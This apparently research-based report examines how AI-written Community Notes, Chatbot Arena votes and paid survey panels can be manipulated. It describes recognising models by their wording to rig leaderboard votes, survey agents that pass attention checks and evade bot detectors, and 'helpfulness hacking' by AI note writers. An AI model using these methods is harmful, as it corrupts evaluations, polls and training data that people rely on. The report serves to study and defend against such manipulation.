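A few accounts produce most of the AI-written notes. Seven AI writers produced more than 2,000 notes each during R Street's study, while only one person passed 1,000. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator, which described the people behind such accounts as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six dominant accounts. In June, X's Community Writer produced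 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, according to Miller and colleagues.

X therefore designs the formula that selects notes and also supplies half of the notes that pass. It has limited this conflict of interest by publishing its AI writer's code and holding that writer to the same entry rules and quotas as everyone else's. But an error built into one system can recur across thousands of notes, and on 42% of posts with a visible note, no person had proposed an alternative. The label and the quota apply to accounts, so raters can't tell from either how much of what they read comes from one operator.

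### Raters' time as the target

A note usually needs at least ten ratings to appear, and in June 54% of undecided notes had fewer. R Street calculates that AI writers needed an average of 304 ratings for each note shown, against 908 for people. The most common fault of AI writers is correcting posts that need no correction, such as jokes. Half of the "Not Helpful" ratings on AI notes included the complaint that the note was unnecessary. R Street equates these 277,282 complaints to about 6,900 hours of volunteers' time.

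R Street also projects that 6,193 more AI notes would appear if contributors rated the 7,040 they had neglected. This assumes that the neglected notes are as good as the rated ones. They may well be worse, since contributors can decline to rate notes they don't find helpful.

An operator who wants a false post to go uncorrected could try to waste raters' time by flooding them with plausible but pointless notes. The quotas make this difficult. A hundred failing accounts, each limited to two notes a day, would add 200 notes to the roughly 2,000 that people write daily. The accounts would also stand out, because so few have ever applied.

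### Pleasing raters without being accurate

Quotas can't stop an AI writer whose notes are rated helpful for reasons other than accuracy. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that raters like whether or not they are true. X's writer is exposed to this risk because its training uses data on what people found helpful, and a second model discards drafts that raters would probably dislike. Another filter compares images in a post with the cited sources, but Miller and colleagues judge the finished notes by ratings, views and speed, without independently checking their accuracy.

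Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study in which medical professionals found 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 accurate. That study dates from 2024, before any AI writer joined, so it can't show whether notes rated helpful are still accurate when software is trained to earn that rating. Li and Bakker's results give some reason for concern, because raters judged AI notes better than human notes on sourcing and tone but not on accuracy. They credited AI notes with good sources more often (58.2% against 51.2%) and called them argumentative or biased less often (15.4% against 22.3%), but called them incorrect about equally often (24.0% against 22.6%). These figures record raters' opinions, so they miss any error the raters overlooked. X could look for such errors by having experts check a random sample of published AI notes.

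Accurate notes can also fail. DiResta describes claims that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement disputed the claims, and both people and AI writers proposed corrections, but none of these notes won enough agreement to appear. Because X ties the quota to acceptance, operators gain by choosing easier subjects over divisive falsehoods like these.

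### Whether people will keep taking part

Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues estimate that about 40,000 people write notes each month, and about 605,000 write or rate them. Of the people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. Retention began falling before X admitted AI writers, but competition from them could lower it further if people write to see their notes published.

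To test that motive, the researchers compared newcomers whose first notes scored just above and just below the publication threshold. Such notes should be similar in quality, so any difference in what their writers did next probably comes from publication. Being published raised the chance of writing a second note by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −3.3 to +23.5, so there may be no effect. R Street found that people kept writing 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew. Neither study followed raters over time. Losing raters would do more harm than losing writers, because X's rules let AI write notes but not rate them.

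### Whether AI should rate as well

As of September 2026, only people's ratings decided which notes X showed. X has tested "collaborative notes", in which a contributor can ask an AI for a first draft that people then rate (Engadget, *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*). In July, Elon Musk said that X would message users about posts that receive a note (Campbell, 2026, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*). Meta has a similar shortage of published notes. Laprevotte cites Meta's report that only 6% of proposed notes appear, and its conclusion that the system is too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to more countries. Neither Meta nor TikTok appears to have announced a role for AI in rating.

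R Street proposes adding AI raters to X. Several models would each learn from the past ratings of people with a particular political outlook, and their ratings would be labeled and count for less than a person's. The best argument for this is the backlog of notes, since Laprevotte identifies 178,783 that have high enough average approval but too few ratings. Among those at least 180 days old, 44.3% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

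But a model that imitates left-leaning raters only predicts what such people would think. If it and a model that imitates right-leaning raters both approve a note, the bridging algorithm would count simulated agreement as agreement between real people. The prediction may also add little information, because X's writer already discards drafts that a model predicts raters will dislike. An AI rater trained on the same data would largely repeat that test.

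Giving each AI rater less weight doesn't solve this if there are many of them. Two hundred AI raters at a tenth of a person's weight would count as much as 20 people, and Li and Bakker's notes received a median of only 22 ratings. X would have to cap the combined weight of AI ratings on each note. Alternatively, it could use AI only to decide which notes people see first. That would keep AI ratings out of the score, but they would still influence which notes get the ten ratings they need.

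Li and colleagues suggest helping human raters instead. One model would argue against a note, another would argue for it, and a person would decide how to rate it. This could expose a false claim in a well-written note, but raters who all read the same debate would judge less independently.

Laprevotte proposes that X publish a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those behind several notes it has already published. This rule needs no AI. In a replay of 857,256 notes, it added 35,945 that X had not shown. Raters sampled by X judged these about as helpful as the notes that only X's current system published. Under the rule, one extra hostile rating could not undo a decision to publish. The rule doesn't guarantee similar protection against false favourable ratings, and if X published notes sooner, an operator would probably need fewer such ratings to get one shown.

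## Chatbot Arena: how false votes move a model's rank

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, write a prompt and vote for the better of two answers. Arena picks the two AI models at random and reveals their names only after the vote. On 22 November 2026, its main text leaderboard ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). X shows a note only after people who usually disagree have supported it. Arena has no equivalent test, so a thousand votes from one group can all count.

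Several groups stand to make money from the ranking. AI companies advertise good results, and Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Gamblers also have a stake, because the prediction market described in Struct's *which company has best ai model end of 2025* paid out according to the leaderboard. Under its terms, a bet on Google won if Google and xAI tied, so a change of one place could decide who got paid.

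### From votes to scores

Arena's aggregation rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns wins and losses between pairs into a strength score for each competitor. If models A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the probability that a voter prefers A's answer is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven more than Gemini 4 Argon. Under the formula, voters should prefer the leader's answer in about 51 of every 100 battles between the two. The tenth model was 26 points behind the leader, which should win about 54 of every 100 battles against it. A small number of votes can reverse gaps like these.

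The software calculates the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. A model's score therefore depends on how strong its opponents are as well as on how often it wins, and votes between two other models can change its rank. Suppose A and C have each won 50 of their 100 battles against each other, B has beaten C by 60 to 40, and A and B have never been paired. A and C then have the same score, and B's is 70 points higher. If an operator adds 20 false votes for C over B, their record becomes 60–60 and all three models have the same score. One more false vote for C over B puts A ahead of B, even though none of the false votes involved A.

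In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) trace this weakness to the Borda count, an election rule that gives each candidate points for its position on every ballot. Earlier research showed that fitting a Bradley-Terry model implicitly ranks candidates as a Borda count would. The Borda count is known to be easy to manipulate by misreporting preferences or adding candidates.

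Adding a candidate can change the winner even if every voter is honest. Suppose three voters prefer B to A and two prefer A to B. With two points for first place and one for second, B wins 8 to 7. Someone then adds C, which A's supporters rank between A and B, and B's supporters rank last. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, A now wins 12 to 11, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

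### Recognising a model by its answers

Arena's first protection is to hide the models' names, because an operator who can't tell the models apart can't favour one of them. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) worked with Arena's developers to test this protection in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. Asking "Who are you?" revealed the model's family more than 90% of the time, but Arena throws out votes on answers that contain a model's name.

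The team therefore learned to recognise models by their wording. They sent 22 models 200 prompts in each of eight categories, collected 50 answers per prompt from each model, and trained simple classifiers on how often each word appeared. With the best prompts, the classifiers separated a target model's answers from those of other models with more than 95% accuracy. Maths questions and prompts in languages such as Chinese worked especially well. A company promoting its own model would find this even easier, because it could log everything the model writes and look for a match.

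Huang and colleagues then simulated an attack using about 1.7 million past votes. The attacker voted for the target model whenever the classifier recognised it, and otherwise moved on without voting. Lifting the second-ranked model to first place took 696 votes and 45,000 interactions (prompts submitted, with or without a vote). Lifting the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127 votes and 206,000 interactions. Models at the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move. The last-placed model rose four places with 381 votes.

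The attack needs so many interactions because Arena chooses which models appear. With 129 models in the data, a given model appears in about one battle in 65, or about 698 of 45,000. The figure of 696 therefore seems to cover only battles in which the target was present. A classifier that wrongly flagged 5% of other models' answers would also trigger thousands of mistaken votes. These would be spread over many models and have little effect on the ranking, but they would make the accounts more conspicuous.

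### What the attack costs

Huang and colleagues calculate the cost of the attack by adding the cost of the accounts, the cost of the actions and a fixed cost, which here is the cost of building the classifier. The number of accounts is the number of actions divided by the limit per account, rounded up. Without defences, the attacker needs only one account and actions cost almost nothing, so the total is about the cost of the classifier, an estimated $440. The table applies the formula to the 45,000 interactions above. The $1 account price is illustrative, and $30 is the lowest price SC Media reported for an ID scan with a matching selfie.

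| Defence | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | $440 | $440 |
| 100 actions per account, accounts at $1 | 450 × $1 + $440 | $890 |
| 100 actions per account, ID check at $30 | 450 × $30 + $440 | $13,940 |
| 100 actions per account, accounts at $1, no repeated prompts | 450 × $1 + 45,000 × $2.20 | $99,450 |

Limiting how many actions each account can take does little to stop an attacker unless accounts are expensive. A limit that resets every day does even less, because 45 accounts at $1 each could then submit all 45,000 prompts in ten days.

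The last row looks much more secure because it assumes that the operator has to train a new classifier for every prompt, at about $2.20 each. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a single classifier that was trained to recognise 25 models and still worked on prompts it had not seen in training. Training took a few hours on two specialised processors. An operator with a classifier like this could send a new prompt every time without paying the $2.20.

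### Using the battles without the target

Most of the 45,000 interactions in the first attack are wasted because the target model isn't in the battle. Min and colleagues use those battles too. Their simulated attacker tries to identify both models, works out which result would help the target most, and votes for it.

With 20,000 added votes and perfect identification, this strategy raised the targets by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only on the target. Even when the target appeared in none of the battles, it rose by five or six places. Some improvements took only hundreds of votes. Min and colleagues count every battle as a vote, so their vote counts should be compared with the 45,000 interactions in the earlier study, not its 696 votes.

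A smaller and more realistic test used 25 models, about 23,000 past votes and a classifier that made mistakes. The target models rose by an average of five places when the attacker had the past votes, and by three when the attacker knew only the published scores.

Fleisig and colleagues found a voting rule that needs even less information. The attacker votes for the target when it appears and otherwise votes for the worse answer. These false losses lower the ratings of stronger models, bringing them closer to the target's. On a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models, the rule raised models by up to 15 places. A slower method, which first calculates the effect of each possible vote, raised them by up to 20. Both attacks used up to 10,000 false votes, but a gain of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000.

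These results assume that the attacker identifies the models correctly. In the team's tests, identification was correct more than 80% of the time for most models with downloadable weights, but only 40–50% of the time for proprietary models, where guessing would have been correct 25% of the time. The attacks may therefore help an outsider promoting a proprietary model less than the largest gains suggest.

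### Honest votes on chosen prompts

An operator can also raise a model's rank with honest votes. If a model is unusually good at Hungarian, people who want to promote it can write all their prompts in Hungarian and truthfully choose the better answer. Hungarian then accounts for a far larger share of the ranking than of ordinary use.

Fleisig and colleagues simulated adding up to 10,000 copies of past battles in each model's best language. Models rose by up to 15 places. Reka Core went from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and a small Llama 3.1 model went from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. Adding as few as 500 prompts changed some ranks. Arena could look for a sudden surge of Hungarian prompts, but choosing prompts by whether they involved maths, creativity or other traits gave gains of up to 14 places and would be harder to spot.

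The largest gains may partly reflect luck. The team accepted any language with at least 20 past battles, and a model can easily do well in 20 battles by chance. Copying those battles repeats the lucky results, but the model might do worse on new prompts in the same language. The gains also tended to be larger for models whose best language had fewer battles, which is what we would expect if luck played a part.

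Proof of personhood does not stop this method, because a real person with one account who asks questions in Hungarian and votes sincerely has broken no rule. Identity checks combined with limits on voting would force an operator to recruit many such people, but a company with enthusiastic customers might manage that. If someone reuses the prompts to test later models, those tests will also favor models that are good at Hungarian. Arena shares conversations with companies that are testing unreleased models, so a skewed set of prompts could affect training too.

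### Adding models that the target beats

In the last method, people who submit models add copies of a model that usually loses to the target but does well against the target's rivals. With ten copies, the largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, though most models gained between one and seven. When Fleisig and colleagues added the copies first and then chose favourable prompts, one model rose by 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten.

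Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, makes such copies harder to list. It allows only "first-party foundation models" that are available to the public worldwide, which should keep out lightly altered copies of other developers' models. The version dated 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, accepted any model generally available to the public. But companies can still list several versions of their own models. In November, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each appeared twice in the top 15, with different settings. This is not improper, but it still allows a company to add models that affect its rivals' scores.

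### How much protection size gives

Fleisig and colleagues varied their data from a quarter to twice its original size and found that the number of false votes needed for a given gain grew roughly in proportion to the size of the data. Their attacks used up to 10% of all votes, which would now be about 924,000 votes on Arena's text leaderboard. Arena's specialised leaderboards, such as those for coding and search, are closer in size to the data they tested.

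The total does not reliably indicate how many false votes a model needs to overtake one close rival, because that depends on how many votes the two models have and how far apart their scores are. In early September, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese news site, Claude Fable 5 led with 1,507 points from 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 was second with 1,505 points from 72,099. If Fable 5 had won half its battles and other scores had stayed fixed, about 160 false votes against it would have removed the two-point lead. At one appearance in every 65 battles, an attacker would need roughly 10,000 battles to cast those votes.

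A new model's rank is even easier to move because it has fewer votes. Arena lists a model once its rating is stable and it has at least 1,000 votes. A model that has won 500 of 1,000 battles against equal opponents gains about 32 points from 100 false wins, more than the gap between first and tenth place in November. Arena usually collects more votes than the minimum. It also marks a score as preliminary if it comes from votes cast before the model's release, so an operator would have to keep voting after the release for the gain to last.

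### What has happened in practice

No published study appears to show anyone rigging the live leaderboard with false votes. Huang et al., Min et al. and Fleisig et al. all ran their attacks on copies of past data, and Fleisig et al. give ethical reasons for leaving the live rankings alone. Min et al. came closest to a live test when they checked whether their classifier could recognise three models from answers on the real site. It identified between 22 and 30 of every 30 answers.

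In January 2025, Arena told Huang and colleagues that it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate the ranking. This is weak evidence that there were none, since a careful attacker would try to look like an ordinary voter. An anonymous forum user has claimed to have rigged votes to win bets on the leaderboard. Arena replied that its protections would have stopped the attack, but neither side appears to have published enough data to show who is right.

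Companies have also gained an advantage without false votes. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned to appeal to voters, and that this version reached second place. The version released to the public lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that had done well in the battles. To have a model listed on the leaderboard before its public release, a company must now confirm in writing that the model is identical to the version it plans to release.

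Arena still lets companies test several unreleased variants privately and choose which to release. The Decoder reports that researchers want to limit the number of variants and keep all the results visible. If a company releases the variant with the best score, that score is probably partly luck. Fresh votes after release should remove the luck, but they can't remove an advantage gained by tuning a model to voters' tastes.

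### Testing the defences against false votes

When Huang and colleagues wrote their paper, Arena already had bot protection, activity limits and a search for malicious users, and was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. How well logins keep out fake voters depends on the evidence they require. At the 26 cents reported by the University of Cambridge for an American phone verification, 450 accounts would cost $117. Arena's current policy sets detailed rules for models but none for checking that voters are separate people. Stronger checks would make fake accounts more expensive, though Huang and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous.

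Requiring a CAPTCHA for every action would raise the cost of an attack. At an illustrative price of $2 per thousand, paying a service to solve 45,000 CAPTCHAs would add only $90. Honest visitors would also have to solve one for each vote.

#### Looking for unusual voters

Huang and colleagues also tested a statistical method for finding suspicious accounts. It calculates how probable an account's votes would be if an ordinary user had cast them, and flags the account if its votes are less probable than those of 99% of simulated ordinary users. The method would therefore also flag about one honest voter in a hundred.

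The search caught attackers who voted at random in battles without the target. It failed against attackers who followed the published ranking in those battles, because their votes looked normal. Min and colleagues found that their own attacker could cut the detection rate to 20% by mixing in about 20% normal votes, while losing less than 15% of the gain in rank. Spreading the votes over many accounts makes detection harder still, because each account casts fewer suspicious votes. In the example with 450 accounts, each would cast only one or two votes on the real target.

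An attacker who always abstains when the target model is absent is easier to catch. Min and colleagues tested a rule that suspends an account after 100 identical choices in a row, and it removed 80% of that attacker's gain. Fleisig and colleagues suggest stopping people from viewing many battles without voting. An attacker can evade both measures by voting normally in the other battles.

Arena could publish slightly false scores to catch people who copy the ranking. Huang and colleagues found that adding random noise to the scores made attackers who relied on them easier to tell apart from real voters. More noise made detection easier but put more models in the wrong order for honest readers. Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so an attacker might be able to estimate the true scores anyway. An attacker could also have a language model judge the other battles on merit,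 which would produce plausible votes without using the ranking.

Discarding surprising votes has a similar drawback. Min and colleagues tried removing every result in which the losing model had more than a 70% chance of winning, but their attacks still raised the target model by six or seven places. If a model really has a 75% chance of winning, a quarter of honest votes should go against it, and this filter would discard them all. The filter would therefore make it harder for honest votes, as well as false ones, to change the existing ranking.

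#### Changing the formula

Fleisig and colleagues suggest limiting the effect of deliberately chosen prompts by grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. Flooding the site with Hungarian prompts would then not increase Hungarian's share of the result. But if 40 languages each counted for a fortieth, a few votes in a rarely used language would have as much influence as many votes in English, and an operator could target the smallest groups. The team also proposes a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which each additional similar comparison counts for less, but has worked it out only in theory.

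Fleisig and colleagues' defence against added models borrows from elections in Nauru, which uses a harmonic version of the Borda count. A candidate gets one point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third, so positions near the bottom of a ballot matter little. Kiribati uses the ordinary Borda count in some elections. Research they cite found similar tactics in both countries, but the tactics were much less successful in Nauru.

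To apply this to Arena, they rank the models by head-to-head results and give each win the weight

(1 − β) + β/r

where r is the winning model's rank and β sets how far the formula departs from the standard one. At β = 0.75, a win by the top model counts as 1 and a win by the tenth counts as 0.325. The largest gain from added models fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. The change therefore prevents the most extreme results without making the typical model harder to promote. It also reverses the order of about 3% of pairs of models when nobody is attacking. At β = 1, the average gain rose to 4.39, so a stronger dose makes matters worse. The team did not test whether the new formula also resists false votes or chosen prompts.

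#### Treating close scores as ties

Arena could also stop small differences from deciding ranks. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* that reversing three carefully chosen votes, deleting five or adding nine was enough to change first place in a set of 57,477 Arena votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) similarly found that removing 0.003% of votes could change the top of the ranking. These figures show how close the scores are, but they don't measure how hard an attack would be, because a real voter can't delete or reverse other people's votes, or choose which models meet.

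Oyarhoseini and colleagues then required the new leader to be ahead by more than the margins of error of both models. Changing the leader under this rule took about 13 times as many altered votes on average across their data sets. In the September ranking, Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 had margins of 5 and 4 points, so Arena would have called their two-point gap a tie. Small attacks would be pointless if readers and betting markets accepted the tie, but attackers would still have an incentive if a market paid out on the highest score.

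#### Choosing who votes

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena has turned 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into battles since March, and has counted the resulting votes since 12 May. Arena did this to gather more votes, but it could also check for false votes by comparing scores from these battles with scores from battles that visitors sought out, much as X checks a note against ratings it has requested. An operator could still open large numbers of ordinary chats, but only about one in ten would produce a battle. The comparison would have to allow for different prompts, since these chats tend to include longer and harder questions and more coding.

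## Paid online raters: whether AI is already answering, and what false answers do to trained models

Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for free. Pollsters, researchers and AI companies also pay people for judgments, and the fee is the same whether those people do the work themselves or hand it to a program.

A survey panel is a standing pool of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires. Many academics use a panel called Prolific. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts its pool of active American workers at about 102,000. A researcher posts a study, eligible members take part, and they receive their fee once the researcher approves the work. Annotation firms supply AI companies in much the same way, but their raters usually compare or correct a chatbot's answers. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for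 small online tasks, served both researchers and AI companies until it closed on 30 September 2026. The closure also removed its workers from SageMaker Ground Truth, Amazon's service for labelling training data, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026).

### From a rater's choice to a chatbot's behaviour

An AI company uses raters' choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, a program that takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. Training fits these scores to the raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which Arena also uses. Arena gives each chatbot one score, whereas a reward model can score any answer, including those no person has rated.

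The company then trains the chatbot against the reward model. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity that training tries to maximise is the average of

r − β × (drift from the original chatbot)

where β sets the penalty for moving too far from the version that the company started with. Without the penalty, the chatbot would tend to find odd answers that score well only because the reward model has misjudged them. Some companies skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly on the raters' choices, but they depend on the same choices.

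False answers in preference data change a scoring rule that the company then applies to a huge number of answers its raters never saw, so they have a wider effect than false answers in a poll, which change the result of that poll.

### An artificial survey respondent

The best-known warning about paid panels is Westwood's (2025) *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a program that completes surveys without human help. One part reads the survey page, including pictures and sound, and enters the answers with imitated mouse movements, reading pauses and typing errors. The other part, OpenAI's language model o4-mini, generates the answers. For each survey, it receives an invented person's age, education, income, home state and other details, and it keeps a record of its earlier answers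 so that later ones are consistent with them.

Westwood tested the program on 20 attention checks, questions researchers use to catch people who aren't reading. The program made ten errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a language model and hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution. When a question asked humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it typed 17 every time.

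To save time, Westwood generated the test answers without running the part of the program that operates the browser. The 99.8% figure therefore shows that the answers were good enough, but it is little evidence of whether a panel would have noticed how the program moved the mouse and typed. He did show the complete program entering data on a live survey site, but the survey was his own.

He then took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential election, averaging 1,599 respondents each, and calculated that between 10 and 52 false answers would have put the other candidate ahead. The number is small because the race was close. A one-point lead in a poll of 1,599 is 16 people, so 17 extra answers for the trailing candidate would reverse it.

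At Westwood's price of about five cents per survey, 52 false answers cost $2.60. That excludes the accounts, which Westwood acknowledges an operator would have to create and the panel would have to select. If a panel the size of Prolific's American pool invited members at random, an operator would need about 3,300 fake accounts to get 52 fake respondents in alongside 1,599 real ones. At $30 each, the price SC Media gives for an ID check, those accounts would cost roughly $100,000. An operator would need fewer on a panel where members pick studies from a list, because software can claim a place the moment it opens. Westwood thinks polls that recruit by dialling random phone numbers or writing to random addresses are probably immune.

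### Three things that "AI is answering" can mean

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood runs together three situations:

- A person takes the survey and asks a chatbot for help with some answers.
- A person gives an AI agent a link to one survey, and the agent completes it.
- An agent lives inside a managed panel, where it has to get an account, build up a history, receive invitations and avoid notice over many surveys.

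Westwood showed that an AI program can complete its creator's own survey. To threaten the whole field, such programs would have to get into commercial panels, which is much harder because companies like Prolific and CloudResearch keep lasting records of each member's devices and behaviour and look for unusual patterns across accounts. Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, makes the same point in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, where he compares taking your own survey to robbing a piggy bank and getting into a panel to robbing a vault. Westwood replies in the same article that if a professor of government could build such a program, groups that sell accounts for profit could build better ones.

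The distinction is sound, but it comes from interested parties, since one of the letter's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. PNAS, the journal that published Westwood's paper, rejected the letter in May 2026. The letter's complaint that Westwood withheld his code is only partly fair, because he published the code that generates the answers but withheld the scripts that submit them. Outsiders can check how plausible the answers are, but they can't rerun the submission step, which matters most to the dispute.

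The letter also disputes a second paper, Westwood and Frederick's *Empirical evidence that AI survey contamination is real and substantial* (2026), which audited one platform by looking at typing speed and pasting. Sehgal and colleagues cite its projection that a 4.4% rate of AI help would inflate one survey estimate by 2.3 percentage points. Rothschild and colleagues reply that the paper gives neither its questionnaire nor its sampling method, and that routine quality checks would have lowered the rate. The audit also can't show which of the three situations it found, because pasted text can come from a person using a chatbot as easily as from an agent.

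Westwood and Frederick were responding to Van der Stigchel and colleagues, who had suspected bots in their own Prolific data because of the pattern of response times. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel's group later accepted a critic's argument that such patterns could not establish that bots were present.

### Counting agents

In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms and ran an automated check for signs that software was operating the browser. The check flagged 11–16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and 1% or fewer everywhere else. The flagged responses looked more like the work of old-fashioned scripts than of language models. When the team had three chatbots take the survey for comparison, the chatbots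 did better than people on nearly every measure of quality, while the flagged responses did badly.

The reliability of these figures depends on the detector, which Prolific built. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by five AI systems and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people. With a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 2.4%, so the detections outside Mechanical Turk could all be mistakes. Missed AI responses are harder to rule out, because the test covered only five known systems and a program designed to evade this detector might have passed.

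Prolific also paid for the study and employs two of its authors, including Gordon. Westwood turned down an invitation to collaborate. He pointed to the company's financial stake and said outsiders could not verify the results because Prolific had not made the detector available to other researchers. Gordon told Retraction Watch that the study used participants with high approval ratings, so its figures describe the more reliable members of each pool.

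In October, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) answered much of this objection in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They published their materials and tested 211 people in person to learn how often humans fail AI checks. Of twelve checks, they kept the five that people rarely failed and ordinary AI agents often failed. The best checks were based on typing, such as whether text appeared unusually fast or evenly. Others used hidden instructions that only software would read, or questions that few people could answer.

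Every commercial agent that worked from simple instructions failed at least one of the five checks, as did 2.4% of the people tested in person. On Prolific, 6.0% of respondents failed. With a sample of 200, the team could not statistically distinguish that rate from the in-person one. The rate was 8.6% at Verasight, 10.8% on CloudResearch's Connect, 19.6% at Qualtrics and 41.0% on Mechanical Turk.

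*From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026), a commentary in the same journal, describes these results as significant penetration by AI bots on every platform. That claim goes further than the data because, as Zhang and colleagues say, a real person who looks up an answer or pastes in some text can also fail the checks. If people on Prolific fail as often as people in the laboratory did, and the checks catch every agent, the 6.0% implies that about 3.7% of respondents were not people answering unaided, with a wide margin of error.

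### Counting people who ask a chatbot

Agent detectors may miss real people who ask a chatbot for answers. Earlier estimates of how often people do this ranged from 0% to 35% and relied on self-reports or error-prone detection. Sehgal and colleagues instead observed it by matching chat histories to work records by time. Their data came from 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and were willing to share both records, and covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026.

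Workers used ChatGPT on 1.00% of the submissions, and the rate did not detectably rise over the three years. Of these workers, 68.4% used it on at least one submission, but 21 people accounted for 64.1% of the assisted submissions. The true rate across Prolific could be lower, because everyone in the sample was a regular ChatGPT user, or higher, because three-quarters of them also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see.

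Other studies give higher figures because they look at tasks for which people are more likely to use AI. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) recorded the keystrokes of 928 people on Prolific and found typing consistent with AI use or other outside help in about 9%. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found that under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk gave AI-assisted answers, but found no autonomous agents.

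| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | Respondents whose browser appeared automated | 11–16% on Mechanical Turk, 1% or less elsewhere |
| Zhang and colleagues | Respondents who failed any of five AI checks | 6.0% on Prolific, 41.0% on Mechanical Turk |
| Asher and colleagues | Participants whose typing suggested AI or outside help | about 9% on Prolific |
| Xu and Malkin | Participants with AI-assisted answers | under 10% on Prolific, over 80% on Mechanical Turk |
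| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions in which ChatGPT supplied part of an answer | 1.0% on Prolific |

On the better panels, agents were rare in 2026, and most AI use came from real people taking shortcuts. Mechanical Turk, which no longer exists, was far worse on every measure. Systems that anyone can enter may be even worse. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that bots generated 76% of the responses to a British government consultation on smoking. The consultation paid nobody, so whoever ran the bots presumably wanted to influence the result.

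None of these studies measured annotation firms, and survey panels are only a rough guide to them. Some of Sehgal and colleagues' findings are still relevant, because a preference label is both an evaluation and a choice between two options. More than half of the AI-assisted submissions used AI for attitudes, preferences or evaluations, and more than half used it for choices, ratings or exact answers. Prolific's detector for AI-written text screens only open-ended questions, so it would miss a rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and clicks that one.

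### Whether the economics will hold

Zhang and colleagues also commissioned one agent from a designer who knew all their checks and could practise against the survey. None of the checks it faced ever caught it, though the designer did not try to beat reCAPTCHA, a commercial bot detector. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and each survey cost $6.23 to complete but paid only $1. The team concludes that nobody could profit from this.

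Cheaper agents are catching up with commercial ones. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine agents through the same survey 40 times each. Three of the agents combined freely downloadable models with free software and ran on a single computer with a high-end graphics card, so once the team had the machine, the only cost was electricity. These three passed most of the checks and sometimes did better than commercial products. Every agent failed at least one check, but not always the same one. For example, hidden instructions exposed the free agents, while a log of pasting exposed two of the commercial ones.

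The cost argument applies only to people who want the survey fee, because an operator who wants to change a result doesn't need to make a profit. Fifty-two responses from the undetected agent would cost $324, which is trivial for a political campaign, and the operator would get back a dollar for each one. A poll's protection against this kind of attack is the difficulty of getting enough accounts selected.

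### How much a false preference label matters

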